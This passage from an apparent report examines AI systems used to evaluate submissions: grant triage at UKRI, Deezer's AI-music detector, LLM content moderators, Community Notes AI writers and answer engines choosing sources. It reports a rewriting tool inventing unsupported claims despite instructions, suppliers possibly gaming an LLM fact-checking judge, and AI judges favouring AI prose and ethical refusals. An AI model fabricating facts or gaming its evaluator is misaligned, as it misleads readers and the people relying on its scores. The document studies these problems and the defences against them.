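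UKRI's own plans are more cautious. It has promised to halve processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for proposals on topics researchers choose themselves (Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026)). Applications to it have risen by more than 80% over seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

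From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight measures. One is a test of triage, in which UKRI staff screen new applications and can reject some before expert review. A separate measure covers AI assessment and begins with a retrospective trial, which compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. No current applicant can lose a grant because of the trial. UKRI is also funding research on other ways to use AI. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a project that tests four roles for AI, including filtering out weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer.

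### How well AI scores match expert scores

Two studies have tested whether language models can rank grant proposals as experts do. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 proposals for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Six models scored each proposal five times, and the researchers averaged the results. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the highest was 0.33, from Google's Gemma 3 27B. Where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, though there were only 26 such cases.

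The best result came from titles and summaries alone, and full proposals gave no clear advantage overall. A model can't assess a method it hasn't read, so Sandström and Thelwall call the scores pattern-based guesses. The models also agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the experts, which suggests they shared some preferences the experts didn't have.

The experts' scores are a questionable standard for judging the models. A well-known analysis of the same competition found that women had to be considerably more productive than men to get similar scores. The researchers who tested the models removed personal information from the proposals first, so some of the disagreement may be because the models scored more fairly.

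*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test, using 2,267 applications to four UKRI competitions in 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. UKRI allowed access only inside a secure system with no internet connection, so the researchers had to use fairly small models that could run there. They had only the sections on each project's vision and approach.

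Gemma 3 27B again did best. It gave nearly all proposals similar, rather high scores, so the researchers looked only at how it ranked them. They averaged ten scores for each proposal, using slightly different instructions each time. For example, a proposal that gets 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, which ranks it a little above one that always gets 4. The table shows rank correlations, averaged over the four competitions.

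| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI and the average expert reviewer score | 0.26 |
| AI and one expert reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two expert reviewers | 0.24 |
| AI and the average score from panel members | 0.17 |
| AI and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

The AI agreed with individual reviewers only slightly less than another reviewer would have, partly because the reviewers agreed with each other so little. The gap is much larger for panel members, but that comparison is unfair to the AI. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own first scores, which should bring them closer together, while the AI saw neither.

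Given two proposals, Gemma would agree with reviewers on which was better 57% to 61% of the time. Whether this is good enough for triage depends on how many proposals the funder rejects. If AI and expert scores follow a bell curve and have the correlation of 0.26 that Thelwall and colleagues found, rejecting the bottom tenth by AI score would remove about 3.5% of the proposals that experts would put in their top tenth. Rejecting the bottom half, as CRANE did, would remove about 31% of them, compared with 50% if half were rejected at random.

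CRANE may have used a better model than Gemma, and today's best models might rank proposals more accurately. But the 31% is high enough that a funder should test its own model before rejecting so many proposals without a human check. Thelwall and colleagues think AI could be used to find the weakest proposals, replace one reviewer, or award grants too small to justify experts' time, but that people should remain responsible for important decisions.

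Neither study tested whether applicants could game the scores. The Swedish proposals predate language models, and scientists were only beginning to use AI for proposals in 2023. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of experts. Good agreement on older texts would not rule this out, as rewriting experiments on conference papers show. UKRI's retrospective trial will have the same weakness if it uses only past applications, because those applicants had no reason to write for an AI judge.

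### Limiting the number of applications

Some funders discourage AI writing. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. UKRI can reject an application or bar an applicant over research misconduct involving AI (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*). Rees argues that funders can't enforce bans because attempts to detect AI text lead to many false accusations.

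A limit on numbers is easier to enforce. The same NIH notice capped applications at six a year for each lead scientist. This stops anyone from using AI to send dozens, but it does little to prevent a small increase by everyone. If 1,000 scientists each send three proposals a year instead of two, the total rises by 50% and everyone is still well under the cap. CRANE already allowed each member to lead only one proposal, and it still used AI to reject half of the proposals.

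UKRI is working with universities to limit applications to competitions where it expects high demand. If universities choose which proposals to send, the funder has fewer to read, but the universities must sort them. Rees complains that funders' short-term fixes often pass work on to universities in this way. The funder's reviewers also never see the proposals that a university turns down. Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, asks which researchers will lose out from local selection and from UKRI's move to fewer, longer grants.

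Some funders restrict resubmissions. When NERC, UKRI's environmental science council, began doing so, a UKRI spokesperson said that applicants who use repeated reviews to improve a proposal put extra pressure on assessors. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* replied that a limit creates "single points of failure" in a process with a large element of chance.

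The low agreement between reviewers supports that objection. If a good proposal has a 30% chance in each round, three attempts give it a 66% chance overall. Resubmission limits save reviewers' time, but they mean that one unlucky set of reviews harms the applicant much more. AI also weakens the case for these limits a little, because a scientist can have a model rewrite a rejected proposal to look new.

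### Interviews, fellow applicants and lotteries

Interviews test whether applicants understand their own plans, which a generated text can't show. UKRI will use interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards. But interviewing all 714 of la Caixa's applicants for half an hour each would take every panel member 357 hours, or nearly nine 40-hour weeks. Funders have time to interview only a shortlist, which they would still have to draw up from written proposals.

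Finding reviewers is already hard. Sandström and Thelwall report, citing a personal communication, that nine out of ten people UKRI asks for a review decline. UKRI therefore plans more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. If every applicant has to review eight other proposals, each proposal gets eight reviews however many people apply. Having to write reviews also makes applying more work, which may deter people whose proposals have little chance of success.

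The main objection to distributed review is that applicants judge their competitors. In a very large competition, marking down eight rivals hardly improves an applicant's own chances, but in a small one it could matter a great deal. Applicants may also hand the reviews to AI. If they wrote their proposals with AI too, AI would be reviewing AI-written proposals without anyone having planned it.

Some funders have experts identify the proposals good enough to fund, then choose among them by lottery instead of making finer distinctions. This suits cases where compression has left many proposals with almost the same score. It is quick, and further polishing brings no advantage once a proposal has passed the threshold. The title of Bulla and Mikula's preprint, *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, suggests that AI can make funding decisions depend on chance. An official lottery would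 at least be open about this.

But if AI can lift almost any proposal over the threshold, applicants improve their odds in a lottery by submitting as many as the rules allow, so a lottery needs a cap on applications. It also ignores any information left in the scores. Thelwall and colleagues point out that selecting proposals by even a weak AI score would give better results on average than a random draw, as long as the score tends to agree with the experts. That advantage could disappear if applicants learned to write for the AI, which wouldn't help them in a random draw.

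### Giving more weight to track record

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to look at evidence that AI can't easily produce, especially what applicants have done before. They suggest still using AI in assessment, to build a fuller picture of each applicant and to shortlist people whose records are consistent with the claims in their proposals. Such a system would use sources outside the proposal, so better writing alone would do less to improve an applicant's assessment.

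Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar change when written proposals stopped predicting good work. They gave more weight to past ratings, which hurt newcomers who had none. Rees and Wilsdon see the same danger in research funding, where money already tends to go to people who have had it before. Rees wants funders to judge applicants' records by what is reasonable for their career stage, and RoRI warns of bias against early-career researchers, less prestigious institutions and emerging fields. Past papers may also become weaker evidence as AI makes them easier to write.

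Favouring people with good records can also hold back whole subjects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. The researcher has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner organisation. A rival who proposes to study a widely used English-language system has all of these, along with preliminary results. A panel could fairly call the rival's project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing on that basis, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it lacks the earlier research that makes a new project look feasible.

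Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support good questions before those questions can lead to a competitive proposal. Someone would still have to decide which questions are good, with even less evidence than a normal application provides.

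## Platforms that use AI to filter AI-made uploads

A music streaming service can carry every song that anyone uploads, so accepting one doesn't mean rejecting another. La Caixa, by contrast, had money for 34 grants and had to choose among its applicants. The streaming service judges each song separately and decides whether to keep it, label it or recommend it, which is called moderation. The important choice is how much evidence to require before acting. Software that flags songs on slight evidence harms innocent musicians, but requiring strong evidence lets through much of what the platform wanted to stop.

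AI evaluators can also be used to detect whether a machine made a submission. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses AI for this purpose, whereas recruiters and reviewers use it to judge how good a submission is.

### AI music on Deezer

Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written prompt into a complete song. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel's (2026) *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) reported just over 50,000, or 34%. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* later reported about 75,000, or 44%. Judging by these figures, the number of other tracks stayed between roughly 90,000 and 100,000 a day, so AI accounts for nearly all the growth in daily uploads. Some of those other tracks may be AI music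 that Deezer's detector missed.

AI tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, with play counts manipulated to collect royalties. If 85% is typical, genuine streams of AI tracks are less than 0.5% of all streams.

Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, but the 85% figure is a share of streams, not uploads. A few heavily manipulated tracks could produce most of the streams even if most uploaders only hope for an audience and don't find one. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if the industry sees AI music as a fraud problem.

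Deezer keeps AI tracks on the platform and labels them, but leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. By the end of 2026, it plans to let users hide AI tracks and the related artists from search results.

Losing recommendations can make mass uploading unprofitable. If 1,000 generated songs cost $30 to make and upload, and each earns an average of 5 cents, mostly from recommendations, the uploader makes $50 in revenue and $20 in profit. If the platform stops recommending the songs and they lose nine tenths of their listeners, revenue falls to $5 and the uploader loses $25. Deleting the songs would remove the remaining $5, but it would harm a musician whose work was flagged by mistake much more than withholding recommendations would.

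Fraudsters who generate their own plays don't need recommendations, so only Deezer's refusal to pay for fake streams hurts them directly, and Deezer must first detect those streams. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, explains that someone with thousands of AI tracks can spread the fraud across them. Each track then needs fewer fake plays, so it is less conspicuous.

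AI uploads have kept growing since Deezer adopted these measures. Nobody knows how many tracks would have arrived without them, so the growth doesn't prove that the measures have failed. Distributors can also send the same song to many streaming services at once, and an uploader who earns money elsewhere has little reason to stop because of Deezer.

### How the detector works

Deezer has published no error rates for the detector it uses, but its researchers have described similar ones. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) shows how one works. Many generators create a compressed version of a song and then expand it into sound in several steps. They often expand it by inserting zeros between the existing values and smoothing the result with a filter learned in training.

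Inserting seven zeros after each value makes the signal eight times longer. It also copies the signal's spectrum (the strength of each frequency) into higher frequencies at regular intervals. The filter usually can't remove every copy, so small peaks remain, and later steps copy those peaks again. Encodec, an open model, expands its signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total of 320. The theory predicts 320/2 + 1 = 161 peaks.

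The peaks' positions depend on the generator's design, not the music it learned from. The researchers trained another model, DAC, four times with different music or random starting values, and the peaks appeared in the same places each time.

The detector finds the peaks by averaging a song's spectrum over time, which blurs out the melody, and subtracting the smooth background. A simple statistical model then weights each frequency and adds up the evidence. In tests, it correctly identified more than 99% of songs from the generators it had trained on and 99.97% of human recordings.

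This evaluator has no musical preferences, so the self-preference seen in résumé screening can't arise. But the peaks also don't show whether a song is good or why someone uploaded it. Moussallam says Deezer doesn't object to people using computers to make music for other people, and that its target is the automated upload of thousands of songs. This kind of detector can't distinguish between the two based on a single track.

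### When the generators change

A detector that looks for the marks of particular generators can fail when a new one appears. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes a detector trained on real songs and on copies compressed and expanded with music models. It was right 99.8% of the time, and it couldn't have succeeded by learning to recognise a genre, because both versions contained the same music. But when the researchers trained it on one family of models and tested it on another, it usually missed almost all the AI-made copies. It seemed to label audio as human unless it detected the marks it had been trained on.

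New generators therefore mainly cause detectors to miss AI tracks, not to mislabel human ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI tracks, and then a new generator that it can't recognise starts producing a fifth of all AI uploads. The detector now catches only 76% of AI tracks, but it is no more likely than before to mislabel a human musician's work.

Detectors handle some unfamiliar versions of music generators better than others. The detector that looks for peaks caught nearly all songs from two Suno versions it hadn't trained on, but only 40% from an unfamiliar version of Udio. The researchers suspect Udio had changed its model's design. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) tested an older detector without retraining it. Its AUC was 0.997 on Suno v3.5 and 0.714 on Suno v5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer tracks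 also had a higher sampling rate, which may explain some of the drop.

Retraining a detector can be quick. Dugelay and colleagues trained theirs in under five minutes on consumer hardware. But a platform must first notice the new generator and collect examples of its output. Wendel reports that Deezer can extend its detector to almost any generator once it has examples, and that the company has made progress on detecting AI music without them.

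*IncrementDET* (2026) tested how well a detector catches tracks from a generator it has no examples of, leaving out each of twelve generators in turn. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human tracks, the detector caught 68% of tracks from the missing generator. On Deezer, that error rate would mean about 4,500 wrongly flagged human tracks a day.

*MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) describes a detector trained only on human music, which flags whatever looks different. It outperformed conventional detectors, especially on unfamiliar generators. However, a detector that treats unfamiliar music as suspicious could be more likely to wrongly flag the work of experimental musicians. Adding a check for atypical music to the system in *IncrementDET* made its results slightly worse.

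Afchar and colleagues call detection a cat-and-mouse game and compare it to antivirus software, which needs regular updates. But there is little direct evidence of an arms race so far. Generators may change just because their makers want better sound, and detectors then need updating even if nobody is trying to evade detection. Altering the audio can make some detectors miss AI tracks, but none of these studies measured how often uploaders do it.

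### How many flags are right

How far a platform can trust a flag depends on how much AI music it receives. Let *p* be the share of uploads that are AI-made, *c* the share of AI tracks that the detector catches, and *w* the share of human tracks that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

*cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

The table shows the results for 10,000 uploads and a detector that catches 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

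| AI share of uploads | AI tracks flagged | Human tracks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. When AI tracks are rarer, it catches fewer of them and flags more human tracks by mistake. Deezer is close to the top row. A small record label that licenses the same detector to check its own artists might be close to the bottom row, where a flagged track is no more likely to be AI-made than human-made.

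Even in the top row, where the figure is 99%, a musician has a 1% chance of a wrong flag on each track. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks a day, that error rate would produce 900 wrong flags a day, or about 330,000 a year. The detector that looks for peaks had an error rate of 0.03% on human recordings, which would still produce about 10,000 wrong flags a year.

Human music also makes up a larger share of what is flagged when measured by streams instead of uploads, because so many AI tracks have hardly any listeners. If AI tracks get 2% of streams, and wrong flags are as common among popular songs as among obscure ones, about a third of all streams of flagged songs would be of human music.

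### Who bears the errors

Everyone who shares the royalties loses a little money when a detector misses an AI track, but a single musician bears all the harm when it wrongly flags a human one. Dugelay and colleagues call this an asymmetric threat and warn of irreparable damage to the musician's income and reputation. They want platforms to treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence for a person to consider, much as ICLR did with labels on reviews.

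A person can't settle whether a song is AI-made just by listening. Deezer's survey with the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. Random guessing on each song would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3% who succeeded is below chance. The AI songs may have misled people, or many may have declined to guess. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as the musician's original recordings. Spending ten minutes on each of 90,000 flags a day would take 15,000 hours of daily work, so a platform could realistically examine only appeals.

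People can still find a song wrongly labelled as AI-generated through search today, but Deezer's planned search filter will hide it from anyone who turns the filter on. In the same survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music.

There is no clear right way to label songs that combine human and AI work. Moussallam says Deezer flags an album when the signs of AI are strong enough, but can't tell whether a person wrote the lyrics or exactly which parts a model made. Afchar and colleagues warn that a detector's score is not the percentage of a song that is AI-made.

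*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to measure what percentage of a song is AI-made by looking at its separate parts. Below 5 kHz, AI drums differed clearly from real ones, AI vocals differed only slightly, and AI bass showed essentially no difference. A detector that relied on these differences would be more likely to give an AI label to a musician who generated only the drums than to one who generated only the bass.

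### Language models as moderators

Platforms that host text more often check whether a post breaks their rules than who wrote it. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven AI systems for detecting hate speech and found that the choice of system largely determined how a sentence was classified. They used 1.3 million generated sentences, including some neutral or positive ones that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall meaning (Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*). Changing models can therefore change which posts a platform removes, even if its rules stay the same.

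Models can also have different standards from users. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two models judge 49,938 pairs of chatbot answers that people had also compared. Some answers were refusals on ethical grounds, for example because a request might cause harm. Others were technical refusals, for example because the chatbot had no access to current news. The table shows how often each kind of refusal won, lost or tied.

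| Judge | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but lost about equally often with both. This is partly because GPT-4o declared fewer ties overall. Pasch's regressions, which adjust for features such as length, still show a difference. An ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o. Pasch suggests that because developers train models to value caution, the models favor it when judging other models' answers.

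Chatbots wrote all the answers in this study, so it can't show whether a model judges machine-written text differently from human text. It also concerns refusals, not posts that a platform might remove. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tests AI moderators on both synthetic and human-written material, but the two sets come from different sources and differ in more than who wrote them, so a gap in accuracy couldn't be attributed to authorship alone.

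A direct test would have a model reword human posts without changing their meaning, then check whether the AI moderator's decisions changed. None of these studies did that. The résumé experiments give some reason to try it, because their AI judges favoured AI wording. If moderators do the same, a hostile post in smooth AI prose might stay up while a blunter human version was removed. The studies also offer no direct evidence of an arms race between people who post and AI moderators.

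### People as the final judges of AI notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, leaves the final decision to people. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm scores notes higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them. Suppose two notes each have the approval of 140 out of 200 raters. A note with 70 supporters on the left and 70 on the right does better than one with 95 on the left and 45 on the right. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets enough support from both sides.

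Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes, which raters see with an AI label. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more helpful on average, but X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

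Timing probably explains much of this. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. The algorithm favours notes with more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

X's own AI writer now has a much larger role. It produced 52% of the notes that X showed in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. People still matter as writers, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-proposed note.

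Other models screen the AI writer's drafts before people see them. In the largest feed of posts, the writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts over four weeks, and the screening models let through notes on 8,981 of them. Raters found the notes helpful enough for X to show them on 946 posts, only about one in ten of those whose notes passed screening.

An earlier filter, which chooses the posts worth a note, discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people later wrote successful notes. Miller and colleagues could measure this loss only because human volunteers could still write about any post.

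X limits how many notes an AI writer may propose each day based on the ratings of its earlier ones. It subtracts the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful, then divides by the total number of notes. A writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 scores 10% and may propose 50 notes a day. A score of 20% raises the limit to 500. Unlike NIH's cap of six applications a year, which is the same for every scientist, X's limit lets writers of useful notes propose more and restrains those who waste raters' time.

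An AI writer can still learn to please raters without being accurate. X trains one of its writing models on what people found helpful in the past, and neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues measure success with an independent fact-check. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study was published in 2024, before AI writers joined. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for a writer to succeed by flattering one side, but both sides can believe the same mistake.

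Human attention also limits how far the system can grow. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and more than half of undecided notes have fewer. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) studied notes that an AI drafts and then revises after volunteers suggest changes. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, but X still showed a smaller share of them than of other AI notes or human ones. These notes were mostly on posts with no other notes, and few people rated them. Each revision also counts as a new note, so repeated revision requires still more ratings from the same volunteers.

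## Web pages rewritten to be chosen by AI answer engines

An AI answer engine, such as ChatGPT's web search or the AI Overview at the top of Google's results, replies to a question in prose and links to some of the pages it drew on. A language model picks those pages, and its choices affect how many readers a website gets. The model therefore acts as an evaluator, and publishers have begun using other models to rewrite their pages so that it will choose them.

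### How an engine chooses its sources

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps behind ChatGPT's answers. They put 80 questions to the fast version of ChatGPT 5.5, 20 times each. The model turned each question into its own search queries, about 1.5 per run, and never searched for the user's exact words. The search returned about 23 pages per run, and the model used six or seven as sources. A slower "thinking" version of ChatGPT 5.4, tested on fewer questions, ran almost 12 queries per run, found about 74 pages and used about eight.

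A page therefore has to be retrieved and then selected, and chance affects the outcome. Over the 20 runs of each question, the fast version found an average of 132 different pages, and about 45% of them appeared only once. A publisher who checks a single answer learns little about how visible a page usually is.

### Fewer clicks, but few sites leave

Agarwal (2026) tested how AI Overviews affect websites in a randomised experiment. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that either left the overviews in place or removed them, and the researchers followed their searches for two weeks (ProMarket). When an overview appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary results, but clicks on advertisements didn't change. In an earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an overview.

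Until 2026, publishers could leave Google's AI features only by giving up search traffic. On 31 August of that year, Google let every website leave them without losing its place in ordinary search. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) found that almost none did, based on 14,871 sites that had already told AI companies not to collect their text. A week after the change, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of these sites, and there was no sign of departures by mid-November.

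Publishers may stay in the overviews even if they dislike them. If an overview cuts a search's clicks from 100 to 60, one site's departure won't bring back the lost 40, because Google can write the overview from competitors' pages. The site only loses the clicks its own citation brought. Many owners may also not have considered leaving, since nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google's AI training did so through a one-click service. Either way, the sites that stay have a reason to compete for citations.

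### A contest over five rounds

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated this competition as a closed loop between two players. The supplier represents the publishers and rewrites some of the five pages available for each question. The platform runs the answer engine, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the main experiments.

In each round, the supplier sees the platform's latest defence and rewrites its pages. The platform compares the pages before and after, infers the rules the supplier seems to be following, and updates its defence. The supplier tries to maximise visibility minus a penalty for rewriting, which includes editing work, departures from the facts and the risk of detection. Visibility depends on how much of the answer cites the supplier's pages and how early those passages come.

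The supplier's tool is AutoGEO, which Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. A model explains why an engine used one page more than another, turns the explanations into general rules, and rewrites pages to follow them. In the simulation, AutoGEO added claims that the original pages didn't support, even though it had instructions to preserve the facts.

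Xu and colleagues measured the supplier's visibility on the original pages (*g*₀), after rewriting with the defence switched off (*g*ₐ), and after rewriting with the defence on (*g*_d). They then calculated two scores and added them together:

Defence score = (*g*ₐ − *g*_d) / *g*ₐ

Creator score = (*g*_d − *g*₀) / *g*₀

Suppose a page's visibility is 50, rewriting raises it to 60, and the defence brings it back to 51. The defence score is then 15%, the creator score is 2%, and the net score is 17 points. Xu and colleagues treat the defence score as the benefit to the platform and its users. But it only measures how much visibility the defence removed, so it also rises when the defence harms readers by removing visibility that the page deserved.

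### Warnings and rewards

The instruction-based defence labels pages that look optimised, moves them down the list given to the engine, and tells it to prefer other sources. The proposed defence keeps this penalty but adds a reward for verifiable content. A checking model, GPT-4o-mini, counts the facts that a rewrite makes easier to find and the earlier version supports. Each fact earns credit, up to a limit, and the platform subtracts the credit from the page's suspicion score before ranking the pages.

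For example, a rewritten page about earphones might move the battery life, weight and sweat resistance nearer the top, which earns credit for three facts. Calling the earphones "industry-leading" earns no credit and may make the page look more suspicious.

The table gives the fifth-round results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column of figures is calculated from the two scores.

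| Questions and defence | Gain from rewriting, defence off | Defence score | Creator score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, warning | +0.7% | 2.7 (0.2 to 5.1) | −2.0 (−4.6 to 0.6) | 0.7 (−1.5 to 2.8) |
| Shopping, reward | +19.4% | 14.4 (12.0 to 16.8) | 2.2 (−0.9 to 5.4) | 16.6 (13.7 to 19.6) |
| General, warning | −0.1% | 3.4 (2.2 to 4.6) | −3.5 (−4.7 to −2.2) | −0.1 (−1.1 to 1.0) |
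| General, reward | +9.1% | 11.4 (10.1 to 12.7) | −3.3 (−4.7 to −2.1) | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.3) |
| Research, warning | +0.1% | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.9) | −0.7 (−1.8 to 0.3) | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.1) |
| Research, reward | +6.8% | 8.0 (6.9 to 9.0) | −1.7 (−2.8 to −0.5) | 6.3 (5.3 to 7.3) |

The reward also had the highest net score with two other answer engines, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A harsher defence, which threw out suspicious pages, cut the supplier's visibility on shopping questions by about half and had a net score near zero.

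The net score is a poor guide to which defence is better, however. It can be rearranged as

Net score = (*g*_d / *g*₀) × (1 − *g*₀ / *g*ₐ)

If rewriting would gain nothing with the defence off, *g*ₐ equals *g*₀ and every defence scores zero, however good it is. This almost happened under the warning, where the supplier's rewrites had hardly any advantage left to remove by the fifth round. Under the reward, the rewrites would have gained 7% to 19% in an undefended engine, and the platform removed most or all of that gain. The higher net score is desirable only if those rewrites were better pages.

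There is some evidence that the rewritten shopping pages were better under the reward than under the warning. A language model graded the pages on a scale from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.760 under the reward and 0.724 under the warning. Their factual accuracy grade was also higher under the reward, at 0.820 compared with 0.778. The engine's answers improved less, from 0.506 to 0.520, and readers might not notice such a small difference. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these grades.

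The reported win for both sides depends on treating a creator score within 5 points of zero as no change. In eight of the nine combinations of engine and question type, the creator ended up slightly less visible than if no pages had been rewritten.

### What happens without the reward

Xu and colleagues describe a decline under the warning, in which pages pick up invented details and answers become less useful than they would be without rewriting. Their example is a single page about building games, which gained a promise of "over 100 unique dinosaurs". It ended with four to six unsupported claims, compared with one under the reward. The evidence that answers kept getting worse is weak, because their average grade for clarity, depth and insight was about 0.50 in the first round and 0.51 in the fifth.

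The researchers didn't report results for five rounds without a defence. The closest comparison is a separate test in which the engine searched several times before answering. Answers scored 0.584 without a defence, 0.578 with the warning and 0.600 with the reward. The warning reduced the supplier's visibility by more than a quarter but didn't improve the answers.

### Three judges from different companies

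The simulated platform uses GPT-4o-mini to count supported facts, so the supplier might have learned to game the reward by writing in a way that raises this model's count without improving the pages. To check, Xu and colleagues had models from three companies score the same fifth-round rewrites.

| Judge | Average reward for pages written under the warning | Average reward for pages written under the reward |
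|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.244 | 0.273 |

All three models gave more credit to pages written under the reward, so the difference isn't peculiar to one judge. But it was largest with the original judge, GPT-4o-mini (14%), and smallest with Claude (8%), so some of it may come from gaming that judge. The three models may also have the same biases, just as the résumé judges all favored AI prose. Having people fact-check a sample of pages would provide stronger evidence.

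### Paying for what is costly to fake

This idea also applies outside search. If an evaluator rewards something that is useful to readers and hard to fake, competition to score well should improve the submissions, and Goodhart's law is less of a problem.

Suppose adding a true, useful fact costs a publisher 10 dollars, inventing one costs 1 dollar, and the engine's credit is worth 15 dollars. Without checks, inventing a fact earns a profit of 14 dollars, while adding a true one earns 5. If the engine catches a share *p* of the inventions and gives them no credit, the average profit from inventing is 15(1 − *p*) − 1, which falls below 5 once the engine catches more than 60%. The profit from inventing facts therefore depends on the checker as much as on the content. When Xu and colleagues kept the reward but removed the penalty for suspicious rewriting, the net score turned negative.

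Their checker compares a page only with its own earlier version, so the supplier doesn't control the evidence. When they let the supplier create a second page to support its claims and checked against that page instead, the checker missed many fabrications. The researchers acknowledge that a false claim can still earn credit if it was already on the original page.

The rule also gives no credit for new knowledge. A publisher who spends a month testing earphones and adds the results to a page gets nothing for them, because the old version didn't contain them. A new page can't earn any credit because it has no earlier version. In its tested form, the mechanism mainly pays publishers to present known facts more clearly. That is useful, but readers most need someone to pay for costly research.

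An answer engine could check a page's claims against independent sources, but current engines don't reliably match even their own claims to the pages they cite. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected overviews from 55,393 popular searches. The sites Google cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, but the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the overviews' claims. They contradicted 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7.0%. Claims that cited more credible sources weren't noticeably more faithful to those sources.

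Some true material is hard for anyone to check. A reviewer may find that a chair becomes uncomfortable after an hour, or explain why a cheaper model suits most people. Rewarding facts doesn't directly penalize a page with such material, but a page full of measurements can rank above it. When the simulation's designers considered rewarding explanations too, the net score stayed positive. Rewarding signs of authority looked much riskier, because most of the content it would have credited was impossible to verify.

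### Do simulated publishers behave like real ones?

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking contests between students with contests between copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. Four players at a time edited short texts to rank higher for a query, saw the ranking, and edited again. A program ranked the texts by how closely they matched the query in meaning. The models behaved like the students in one respect: players in both groups copied the winners, and their texts grew more alike.

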